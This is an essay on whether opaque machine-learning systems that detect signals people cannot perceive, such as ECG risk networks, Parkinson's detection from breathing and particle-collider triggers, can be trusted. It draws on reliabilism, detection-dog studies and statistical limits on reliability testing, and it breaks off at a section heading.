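# Opaque machines built from data people cannot perceive: can systems that work but cannot be explained be trusted?

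## What these machines are and which checks they rule out

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin and drawn as wavy lines. In *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data*, Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on more than a million ECGs to predict which patients would die within a year, from any cause. Their test patients included 45,285 whose traces a physician had read as normal. When one patient in that group died within the year and another did not, the network gave the higher risk score to the one who died about 85 times in 100. In a blinded survey, cardiologists mostly could not see the difference between such patients' traces, even after studying 240 labelled pairs.

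These machines work from sensor data, which are measurements recorded by an instrument, such as voltages, X-ray intensities or microwave readings. They use an imperceptible signal in those data, meaning a pattern that predicts something but that people cannot see, because it lies outside the senses or is too faint or spread out. They are also opaque systems, which means that neither their users nor their builders can trace the outputs to reasons they understand. People therefore lack an explanation, an account of how the system gets its outputs that lets a person predict when it will be right or wrong. They can often still measure its reliability, the rate at which it is right under stated conditions. Whether reliability alone justifies relying on a machine is a question about every opaque system, but an imperceptible signal makes the question harder because it removes the easiest way to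 catch a mistake.

### Three ways data can be out of reach

Some data are entirely beyond the human senses. *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson's disease using nocturnal breathing signals* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses radio waves to detect Parkinson's disease in a sleeping person. A device in the bedroom sends out a weak signal that nobody in the room can feel or hear. Software recovers the sleeper's breathing from the reflections off the body, and a neural network turns a night of breathing into a score for the disease.

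Other data are visible, but people still cannot read them. An eye specialist cannot tell from a photograph of a retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman, however long they look. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to do this that was right 86.5% of the time. The differences it uses are too faint, or spread over too many pixels, for the eye to detect.

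Some data are beyond human perception because there is too much of them. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the CMS detector records proton collisions. Its first filter, the level-1 trigger, cuts 40 million events a second to 100,000 and has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each event, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). A physicist could study any one of these events, but not 40 million a second. Two neural networks in the filter now pick out unusual collisions, and they selected more than four billion events in 2024, according to Vami (2026) in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. Sleep recordings pose the same problem at a slower rate. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) gave a network overnight recordings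 of brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals, at 128 readings a second, or about 3.7 million readings per channel over eight hours. From a single night, the network could usefully rank people by their risk of 130 conditions.

The categories overlap. People cannot perceive the radio reflections that the Parkinson's system collects, but its software turns them into a record of breathing, which anyone could observe by watching the sleeper's chest rise and fall. The signs of the disease in that breathing are still too faint for people to pick out. James Parkinson noted a link between the disease and breathing in 1817, yet doctors still diagnose it mainly from tremor and stiffness.

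### How people build one

The procedure is much the same for most of these machines. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-documented example.

The team started by collecting every ECG done in one Swedish region over seven years. Each ECG lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads, which are different electrical views of the heart. Each lead is sampled 500 times a second, so one ECG is a list of 60,000 numbers.

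Each list then needs a label, the recorded answer that the network has to predict. The team took its labels from death certificates, which recorded whether the patient died suddenly of a heart cause within a year. Because nobody produced the labels by reading the trace, the network can come to outperform the cardiologists. But mistakes in the labels can also go unnoticed. A certificate may blame the heart for a death that a stroke caused, and nobody could tell from the trace.

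The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic arranged in 64 layers. In each layer, 128 filters slide along the output of the previous layer. Each filter takes a stretch 16 steps long, multiplies every number in it by an adjustable number (a weight) and adds up the results. The whole network has roughly 17 million weights. The last step produces a probability of sudden death.

At first the weights are arbitrary and so are the probabilities. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output was. For yes-or-no labels a common choice is

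$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If a patient died and the network had put the chance of death at 50%, the loss is 0.69; if it had put the chance at 1%, the loss is 4.6. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. Then it does this again, over hundreds of thousands of traces. No step in the loop refers to hearts, muscle or electricity.

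With 17 million weights, a network can fit the peculiarities of the patients it was trained on and be useless for anyone else. Researchers guard against this with a held-out test, which uses cases from the same source that played no part in training. Obermeyer and colleagues put 40% of their patients in what they call a lockbox before doing any analysis, and opened it only after the journal had provisionally accepted the paper. They divided the data by patient rather than by trace, so that no patient's traces appeared in both sets.

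The CMS physicists train their networks on a random sample of collisions, without labels. A high score marks an event as unlike typical collisions.

A builder can explain every part of this procedure without being able to explain the result. According to Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the values of the weights, so they do not fully determine how the machine solves the problem. They can print the weights, but because the weights interact nonlinearly, reading them one at a time reveals almost nothing about how the whole network will behave. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer called the network "kind of a workhorse model everyone uses" and said the interesting part was the data. If asked why one patient scored high, the builder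 could provide 17 million numbers and the rules for multiplying them, a complete answer that would not help anyone predict the next mistake.

### Three checks, two of which fail together

People who doubt a machine's answer can usually check it by looking at the data themselves, following the mechanism from input to output, or waiting to see what happens.

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has weights as unreadable as those of the ECG network, but hardly anyone minds, because anyone can check its answers by looking at the photographs. Looking can also help explain how a network reached its answer. A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. Zednik, who calls it a heatmap, gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The marked pixels form the shape of a 2, so the viewer can conclude that the network answered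 "2" because the image shows a 2. Zednik points out that this depends on the viewer recognising something in the marked parts taken together, and machine learning is known for finding patterns that nobody can recognise or name.

On an ECG, a saliency map marks a stretch of the line, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that this identifies the place without showing what about it matters. Comparing high-risk traces with low-risk ones does not help much either, because they differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to risk. If such comparisons were easy, the researchers argue, people would already have found the predictors of sudden death.

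The failures of the first two checks are therefore linked. Many tools for following the mechanism end by showing a person something to recognise, and people can't recognise a signal they can't perceive. A cat classifier and the ECG network are both opaque, but people can check the cat classifier's answers, whereas they can't check the ECG network's answer in an individual case when they have to act on it.

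An ordinary thermometer also measures differences people cannot feel, such as that between 38.2 and 38.4 degrees, but there is a theory of how it works. Liquid expands by a known amount per degree, and users can predict from the same theory when the reading will be wrong, as in direct sun or below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Anyone who doubts the thermometer can test it in melting ice. KMWorld's *Tools, senses, and machine learning* similarly distinguishes machine learning from tools such as knives and wrenches, which magnify powers people already have.

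The Parkinson's system uses both sorts of device in series. The first measures breathing from radio reflections. Like a thermometer, it relies on physics, and its readings can be compared with those from a breathing belt. The second infers a diagnosis from breathing, and theory only partly explains how. Researchers have found degeneration in the parts of the brainstem that control breathing, which makes it plausible that breathing carries the information, but nobody can tell from this which feature of a night's breathing produced a given score.

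People can still check these machines by waiting for the outcome, and most of the evidence about them comes from doing so. This check is slow, and it only works on groups, because if a patient with a 7% risk of dying within the year survives, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong. The outcome also comes too late to help that patient. At CMS, even this check is impossible for most of the data, because collisions that the trigger rejects are permanently lost. Vami offers a substitute. Well-known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the events that one of the networks selected, although the network had been given no information about them. This is decent evidence that the network keeps the sort of event physicists care about, but it is evidence by analogy only that the network would keep events involving a particle nobody has thought of.

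### Opaque to whom

Zednik uses a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Humphreys also defines a stricter kind, essential opacity, for systems whose workings a person could not come to know in practice. Different people need to know different elements. In Zednik's example of a program that scores loan applicants, the bank teller needs to know what to type in and which number to pass on, the regulator needs to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the score, and the engineer needs to know which internal variables to change if it does.

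The ECG network divides people in the same way. A cardiologist knows what a bend in the trace means for the heart but cannot read the weights, while an engineer can inspect the weights but may not be able to tell a diseased heart's trace from a healthy one. Neither has the explanation, and they would not automatically find it by working together. Builders also differ in how much they know. Korot and colleagues, who are clinicians, made their retinal network without writing code, on a Google platform that chose the architecture and settings automatically. They list the added opacity among the study's limitations. Later work can reduce opacity, as when Obermeyer and colleagues went on to extract from their network a feature of the trace that people can see.

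### What a test score means

Studies of these machines usually report reliability as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a hospital tests a network on five patients. Two died, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survived, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The network ranks five of these pairs correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The 85 in 100 for the normal-looking ECGs was an AUC of 0.85. Over all 168,914 patients in the held-out test, Raghunath and colleagues report 0.88. The sleep study's main score, the C-index, is similar but also takes account of who fell ill first.

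An AUC measures only how well a machine ranks patients, not what share of the people it flags are ill. That share can change enormously while the AUC stays the same. On patients from the Mayo Clinic, the Parkinson's network had an AUC of 0.85. At the chosen cut-off, it caught 80% of those with the disease and wrongly flagged 27% of those without. A third of those patients had Parkinson's, so about 60% of the flags were correct. If the same network, with the same error rates, screened 10,000 people of whom 100 had the disease, it would flag 80 of them and about 2,700 healthy people, so about 3% of the flags would be correct.

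The Mayo Clinic test was an external validation, a test on cases from a different place, instrument or period. Such tests are used to detect the effects of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is used on. The Mayo patients wore breathing belts, so their results support the system's ability to diagnose from breathing, but not the bedroom radio's ability to measure breathing. Yang and colleagues tested the radio on 53 people.

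Models often score lower outside the hospital where they were developed. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Musa and Musa, 2026) reviews thirteen studies, two of them on PreOpNet, a network that uses an ECG to predict death within 30 days of a medical procedure. Its AUC was 0.83 in the held-out test and 0.71 in Basel. This means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the survivor as the higher risk 17% of the time in the held-out test and 29% of the time in Basel. Some of the drop may be because the Basel patients were all high-risk surgical cases, and patients with similar risks are harder to rank.

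The score can also rise. When Obermeyer and colleagues used their network to predict dangerous heart rhythms, the AUC was 0.72 in Sweden, where they had trained it, and 0.82 in the United States. They suggest this is because American hospitals record such rhythms more thoroughly and risk varies more among American patients. An AUC depends on the network, the patients it is tested on and how those patients are labelled. Six of the thirteen studies that Musa and Musa list, including the one on normal-looking ECGs, had only internal tests.

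## Arguments for and against trusting a system nobody can explain

A test score measures how often the ECG network ranks patients correctly. Even with a good score, a cardiologist still has to ask whether they are justified in believing the network about the patient in front of them. Philosophers took up a similar question in the 2000s, when scientists were already relying on computer simulations too long for anyone to check by hand.

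### Opacity, reliance and trust

Paul Humphreys distinguishes epistemic opacity from a stricter, essential kind, and Durán and Formanek (2018) examine the distinction in detail in *Grounds for trust*. Study can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, because human memory and lifespan are limited.

Durán and Formanek interpret the elements that a person fails to know as the steps of an argument that would justify the result. People may have no access to these steps because the computer produces and discards them too fast, or they may have every step written down but too little time to check them all. A programmer who knows how a processor's circuits work can justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody can do that for the ECG network, which has 17 million weights. A person who looked at one weight every second, without sleeping, would need about 197 days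 to see them all.

Eric Winsberg, who writes about climate models, calls a model opaque when its makers don't fully understand which of its features account for its successes and failures. A model can be opaque in this way even if people wrote every line of it.

Trust can also mean more than reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. They relied on him to be punctual without trusting him to be, so if he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

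Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws a similar distinction using Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's research on how people use words related to trust. Performance trust means believing that something is capable and reliable, and moral trust means believing that it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system that hits enemy vehicles nearly every time but does not account for nearby civilians deserves performance trust but not moral trust. The dispute over opaque systems is mostly about performance trust, and so about when relying on them is justified.

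### The case for relying on results

Durán and Formanek argue that people don't have to check every step before believing a result. If they did, they could not believe much of modern computational science. The argument builds on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a theory on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine today makes a good cup tomorrow likely, but a lucky one from a bad machine does not. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

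On Goldman's theory, the believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists do need reasons for believing this, and they list four grounds:

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its output with measurements.
2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models with different structures and look for results that the models share.
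3. **A history of successes and failures.** Modelling techniques acquire a track record as people use them.
4. **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is in a plausible range. On its own this is weak, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

One example of robustness is a pair of epidemic simulations. One represented individual Italians and their contacts, and the other divided the world into regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second put the share of people affected 5 to 10% higher, and its makers traced the gap to an assumption that people within a region mix evenly. The comparison therefore gave good reason to believe the predicted timing of the peak, but less reason to believe the predicted share of people affected.

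These grounds are weaker for a network trained on sensor data, so trust in it has to depend almost entirely on validation and the track record. A simulation starts from equations that people wrote down, and engineers can verify the program against them. The ECG network has no such equations, so verification can only show that the code does its arithmetic correctly. Engineers can train several networks and compare them, but networks trained on the same death certificates may all make the same mistake. Cardiologists can't say whether a score is plausible for a trace that looks normal to them.

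The methods used to validate a system must also be reliable. Durán and Formanek apply this requirement to each method in turn, and admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. For the ECG network, it goes back through the certificates to the doctors who filled them in.

Medicine has long accepted treatments that work but cannot be explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for more than half a century and are still unsure why it steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed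 cancer and died more often than the comparison group. When causal knowledge is this incomplete, a careful test is better evidence than a plausible mechanism, and rejecting an accurate system because it is opaque could lead to avoidable deaths.

The comparison with aspirin is a good reply to the claim that doctors must always have an explanation, but it gives less support for trusting any particular network. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a network's input depends on the recording equipment and on which patients the staff decide to test. Regulators also approve drugs largely on randomised trials that measure what happens to patients, whereas most networks have only been tested on old records.

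Scientific instruments offer another precedent. In the 1980s the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists were right to believe what they saw through microscopes even if they knew little optics. One reason he gave was that the same structures appear under microscopes that work on different physical principles, which would be a strange coincidence if the instruments were creating them. Eamon Duede has objected that neither the grounds for believing instruments nor the grounds for believing human experts apply to neural networks. He concludes that relying on networks needs a new kind of justification, not that scientists are wrong to do it. He seems right that networks differ from thermometers, which people can calibrate against a theory. His objection has less force against Hacking's argument, because scientists can compare a network with independent methods without understanding it.

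The remaining argument for trust is that human experts are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but nobody can inspect the brain activity that produced it, and the judge may have constructed the reasons afterwards. Wood likewise notes that people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. But reasons are useful even when they are not the true causes of a decision. A radiologist can point to a shadow on a scan for a colleague to check, which is impossible when the signal is imperceptible.

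### Pictures of black holes

Black-hole imaging is a hard test for these arguments because nobody can go to the black hole and check the image. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to get the resolution of a single dish the size of the Earth. The dishes pick up so little of the signal that many different pictures fit the same data. Software must fill the gaps using assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

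The team checks its pictures by making each one with several methods. For the black hole in the galaxy M87, every method produced a ring, but the positions of the bright spots on it varied with the method. The team therefore trusts the ring and ignores the exact positions of the spots.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers could accept opaque machine learning on the same basis. Its main attraction is speed, since images from observations made in 2018 and 2021 were not published until 2024 and 2025. They say the training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should keep track of the biases their choices introduce. Researchers should first test the method on things astronomers have already studied by other means. When they apply it to something new, its results should also agree with those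 of independent methods. If these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little reason to require an explanation too.

Those in favor of trusting such systems cite a search for asteroid trails in old Hubble images. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, which engineers used to train a network that then marked 2,487 more possible trails. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 of these. The network's opacity did no harm, but the astronomers could check each image and discard the third or so they could not confirm.

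PRIMO, a machine-learning method for black-hole images, is closer to the machines whose output people cannot check by looking. It learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots which fine details tend to accompany which coarse structures, and its makers used it to sharpen the image of the M87 black hole by a factor of two. Some of the added detail is finer than the telescope can resolve. Doboszewski and Elder advise astronomers not to rely on that detail, because no independent method can confirm it.

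This is a cautious version of reliabilism. Its drawback is that a machine is most valuable when it finds something no other method can, and agreement between methods cannot confirm such a finding. This is less of a problem for the ECG network, because its results can be compared with the patients' later histories, a check that is not available for the inside of a blurred ring.

### Reliable on which cases?

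The oldest objection to reliabilism, known as the generality problem, is that a process has no single rate of success. Suppose a network is right for 950 of 1,000 patients: 98% of the 900 without pacemakers and 68% of the 100 with them. For a patient with a pacemaker, the network's reliability could be 95% or 68%, depending on which group the doctor puts her in. She also belongs to narrower groups, such as women over 80 with pacemakers, and eventually to a group containing only herself. Someone has to choose the group, because the test results don't determine which one to use.

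The usual reply is to specify the kinds of patients the system was tested on and use it only for them, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing which differences between patients matter. Doctors gave aspirin to children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that follows viral infections. The drug's excellent record did not reveal the danger because nobody had thought to look separately at children with flu or chickenpox.

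An explanation can help by suggesting where a system might fail. Thermometer makers know from theory that direct sun can distort a reading. The builders of a network that uses an imperceptible signal have to guess which conditions might disturb it, and then test their guesses. They need statistics to work out how many cases to test and what a run without failures can prove.

### Debts that pass from one system to another

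The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term intellectual debt for what people take on when they use an answer before they can explain it. He worries less about any single system than about many systems acting on each other's outputs. His example is an out-of-print biology book that two sellers listed on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other seller's, while the other's program set its price at about 127% of the first seller's. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million.

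The people who wrote those programs could have predicted the result if they had seen both rules. With opaque systems, they would have to run the systems together to learn the result. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

A hospital could reply that it only needs to test the combination it uses, as a single system. That would work until the hospital replaced one of the parts. This approach also depends on people noticing the connections between the parts, which may be hidden in the training data.

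Physicists simulate the hot gas around Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, using equations they wrote themselves. When they compared the simulations with eleven observed facts, none matched all eleven. The physics may be incomplete, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the simulations may contain numerical errors. The physicists cannot tell which. Doboszewski and Elder find this more worrying than the opacity of neural networks. A network trained on these simulations would reproduce the fault, and nobody would know what the fault was.

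### Whether a readable model would do as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that people often accept opacity without gaining anything from it. In a 2019 article she argued that builders should use interpretable models, which people can read and follow from the start, for high-stakes decisions. She also criticized the common alternative of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. The second model only approximates the first one's answers, so, as Doboszewski and Elder put the objection, it shows one way the opaque model might work, which may not be the way it actually works.

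Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of facts that people already understand. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found that a rule a few lines long, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, was about as accurate. Anyone who prefers the secret program in such a case ought to explain what it adds.

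Simple rules are harder to write for sensor data. The 60,000 voltages in an ECG have no meaning one at a time, so a rule about the 31,402nd voltage would be readable but useless. Builders could first reduce the trace to measurements that cardiologists know, such as the heart rate and the widths of the waves, and write a simple rule for those. But this discards any pattern that nobody has named, and such patterns may be why the network does better than a cardiologist.

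Rudin's group has also built interpretable networks for images. One classifies a bird by showing which part of the photograph resembles part of a known bird in its training set. This explanation depends on the viewer seeing the resemblance. Physicists disagree about how much accuracy they lose by using interpretable models. Some at the Large Hadron Collider expect a trade-off in general, while astronomers looking for star clusters found that interpretable models produced catalogues about as good as existing ones. Builders should try an interpretable model and publish how it compares with the opaque one, but there is no reason to assume it will always match the opaque one when the signal is imperceptible.

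Some of the disagreement is about who acts on the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments in medicine, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical systems.

### Knowing what the signal has to do with the world

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues that opacity by itself does little to prevent scientists from understanding a phenomenon. She blames link uncertainty instead, a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. In one of her examples, a network classifies photographs of skin cancer. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is connected with the disease, so the network adds to something people partly understand. She contrasts it with a network meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs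 of faces. Its builders had no comparable evidence that faces carry this information, and they could not have found any by learning more about the code.

The Parkinson's system does fairly well by this standard, because the disease damages parts of the brainstem that control breathing. The network that tells men's retinas from women's does worse because, although it is also accurate, scientists have much less idea how the retinas differ or why.

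Sullivan's argument is about understanding, but it also gives reliabilists a reason to be cautious about relying on the retinal network. An unexplained correlation may come only from the way one hospital collected its data, so people have more reason to expect a pattern to hold at the next hospital when the link behind it is known. Researchers can also reduce link uncertainty by studying the disease, without examining the network's inner workings.

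Physicists now face the same issue. In *AI's black box problem*, published in *Physics World*, Malone (2026) asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't or don't understand. Doboszewski and Elder discuss a case that has already arisen in cosmology. Researchers trained a network on simulated universes, and from data on a single galaxy it could estimate the density of matter in the whole universe to within about 10%. Nobody knows how one galaxy could reveal so much. The network failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, and a network trained on the second set also failed on the first. The original network may have found something true about galaxies or something peculiar to one piece of software. Its accuracy on the first set could not settle which, and a physicist would need to know before using it on real galaxies.

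### The detection dog

People have long relied on trained dogs to find drugs or explosives by smells that their handlers cannot detect, even though nobody can follow how a dog gets from the smell to the decision to sit down to signal a find.

Police forces and courts rely on testing to decide whether to trust a sniffer dog, much as a reliabilist would recommend, without requiring anyone to explain how the dog detects a scent. An agency or association certifies a dog and its handler together after a test in which they search for hidden samples. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that its alert justifies a search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

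How far a test can be trusted depends on its design. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) took eighteen certified dog-and-handler teams to a church that contained no drugs or explosives. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the location in two of the rooms. They also hid sausage and tennis balls in some rooms to attract the dogs. Each team searched every room twice, for a total of 144 searches. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false.

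In rooms with red paper, the handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. The paper also drew more alerts than the sausage and the balls did, which suggests that the handlers' beliefs influenced the result more than the dogs' own interests. A dog may respond to a glance or a change of posture, like Clever Hans, the German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's movements. Or the handler may see an alert that the dog did not give. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the observers recorded what the handlers called. It also can't show how many false alerts came from expectation, since the handlers had reason to expect a scent in every room. The average number of alerts was no higher in the rooms with paper.

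In a later experiment, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) had 20 professional and 39 sport teams search three areas, the third of which was empty. They told half the handlers that there were exactly two samples and one empty area, and told the rest nothing about the number. The two groups had similar rates of false alerts, but this may not count against the earlier result, because the instructions don't seem to have made the groups' expectations differ. A survey afterwards found that the informed handlers had been just as ready as the others to expect a sample in the third area. Many teams had missed a sample earlier and weren't told so, so they may have thought that one was still to come.

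The overall figures are more worrying, with 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams giving a false alert in the empty area. DeChant and colleagues add that people commonly train and test dogs when the handler or the examiner knows where the samples are. A team could pass such a test partly by picking up cues from the person who knows the answer.

Testers can keep handlers' beliefs from influencing the dogs' results by including empty rooms and not telling anyone present where the scent is. This requires no theory of smell, which supports the reliabilists. But researchers thought of testing for handlers' beliefs because they already knew about Clever Hans, so they chose the test using some understanding of how the dogs might be going wrong.

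Dogs also illustrate the generality problem. *Canine Olfaction*, a review of research on dogs' sense of smell, describes dogs trained to find potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. The dogs reliably found the pure chemical, but 87% of them missed at least one of four explosive mixtures containing it. Their trainers could not smell the difference. The editorial *Working Dogs* recounts another case, in which a difference in how laboratory staff handled urine samples had been helping medical detection dogs.

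A dog can be reliable with one person and not with another. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs found fewer targets with a second handler than with their usual one, and three of them did not work for the new handler at all. Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasted dogs with guns, which fire the same way whoever holds them. A network is like a gun in this respect, because once its weights are fixed, it gives the same score for the same trace whatever the doctor expects.

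Dogs have an advantage over networks, though, because a handler who sees that a dog is distracted has some warning that its next answer may be wrong. In the study of changed handlers, the more time a dog spent visibly distracted, the fewer targets it found (a correlation of −0.92, though from only nine dogs). Explanations are partly meant to provide this kind of warning. A network will usually return a number for any trace of the right length, even one from a machine with a loose electrode, and that number may look like any other.

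Wood thinks that people who use opaque AI should behave more like dog handlers. They should help train the system, try to trick it to learn its typical mistakes, and take responsibility for deciding when to let it act. Wood admits that the comparison has limits. A dog's mistake is usually confined to one dog on one day, whereas a faulty program may be running on many machines at once. People can also become too attached to machines, like the soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

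The proposal is sensible about responsibility, but the dog experiments give reason to doubt that familiarity with a system is enough to teach people when it will fail. The handlers in the church knew their dogs well and had up to 18 years' experience. People learn to sense when a system is about to fail only if they find out when it has failed. A cardiologist may wait a year to learn whether a warning was right, and will have seen hundreds of other patients by then.

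Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also rely on human judgment. They imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon, and prevents a tragedy. The guard can catch the error because a person can see in the video whether someone is armed. But a cardiologist who reviews a flagged ECG may see only a normal trace, whether the network is right or wrong.

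## How much a test record can prove

When a cardiologist cannot tell from a trace whether a warning is right, the hospital has to rely on the network's record with earlier patients. How strongly that record supports the next warning depends on how many cases it contains, how those cases are related, and how closely the next patient resembles the earlier ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tries a system on 1,000 scans and finds no mistakes. The true failure rate could still be above zero, since a system that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

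$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a machine makes no errors on 1,000 scans, the upper limit on its true error rate is 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were above that limit, a record with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is three divided by the number of scans. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

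One failure in the 1,000 scans would raise the limit to about 0.47%. The hospital would then need nearly 600 more scans, all without a failure, to bring it back to 0.3%.

A scan counts as a trial only if the failure being tested for could have happened on it. If ten of the 1,000 patients were ill and the system caught all ten, the hospital has only ten trials of how well it catches the disease. The approximation is too rough for so few cases, but solving the original equation with $n = 10$ gives a limit of 26%. A system with a perfect record on 1,000 scans might therefore miss a quarter of the people it is supposed to find.

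### Failures too rare to test for

The death rate on American roads is about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. That distance is 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

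That assumes no deaths. If the cars were about as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Waymo's driverless taxis passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so records of useful length now exist, but the cars drove most of those miles after the company had put them into service.

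In civil aviation, the usual target for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. The target is reasonable because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and an aircraft has many such systems.

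Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. Repairing bugs as they are found doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one program's failure rate, they found that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need some 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

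Testing can go faster when a system handles separate cases instead of controlling something continuously. A computer can run the ECG network on stored traces much faster than hospitals record them. But Butler and Finelli note that testers must also check whether each answer was right. For the ECG network, this means knowing what happened to the patient over the following year.

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. Suppose someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for at least another $t$ hours is

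$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. Anyone more confident than this must have had good reasons before the test began. Extremely reliable systems exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using many copies for a long time, and could not have shown it beforehand by testing.

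### What engineers add to testing

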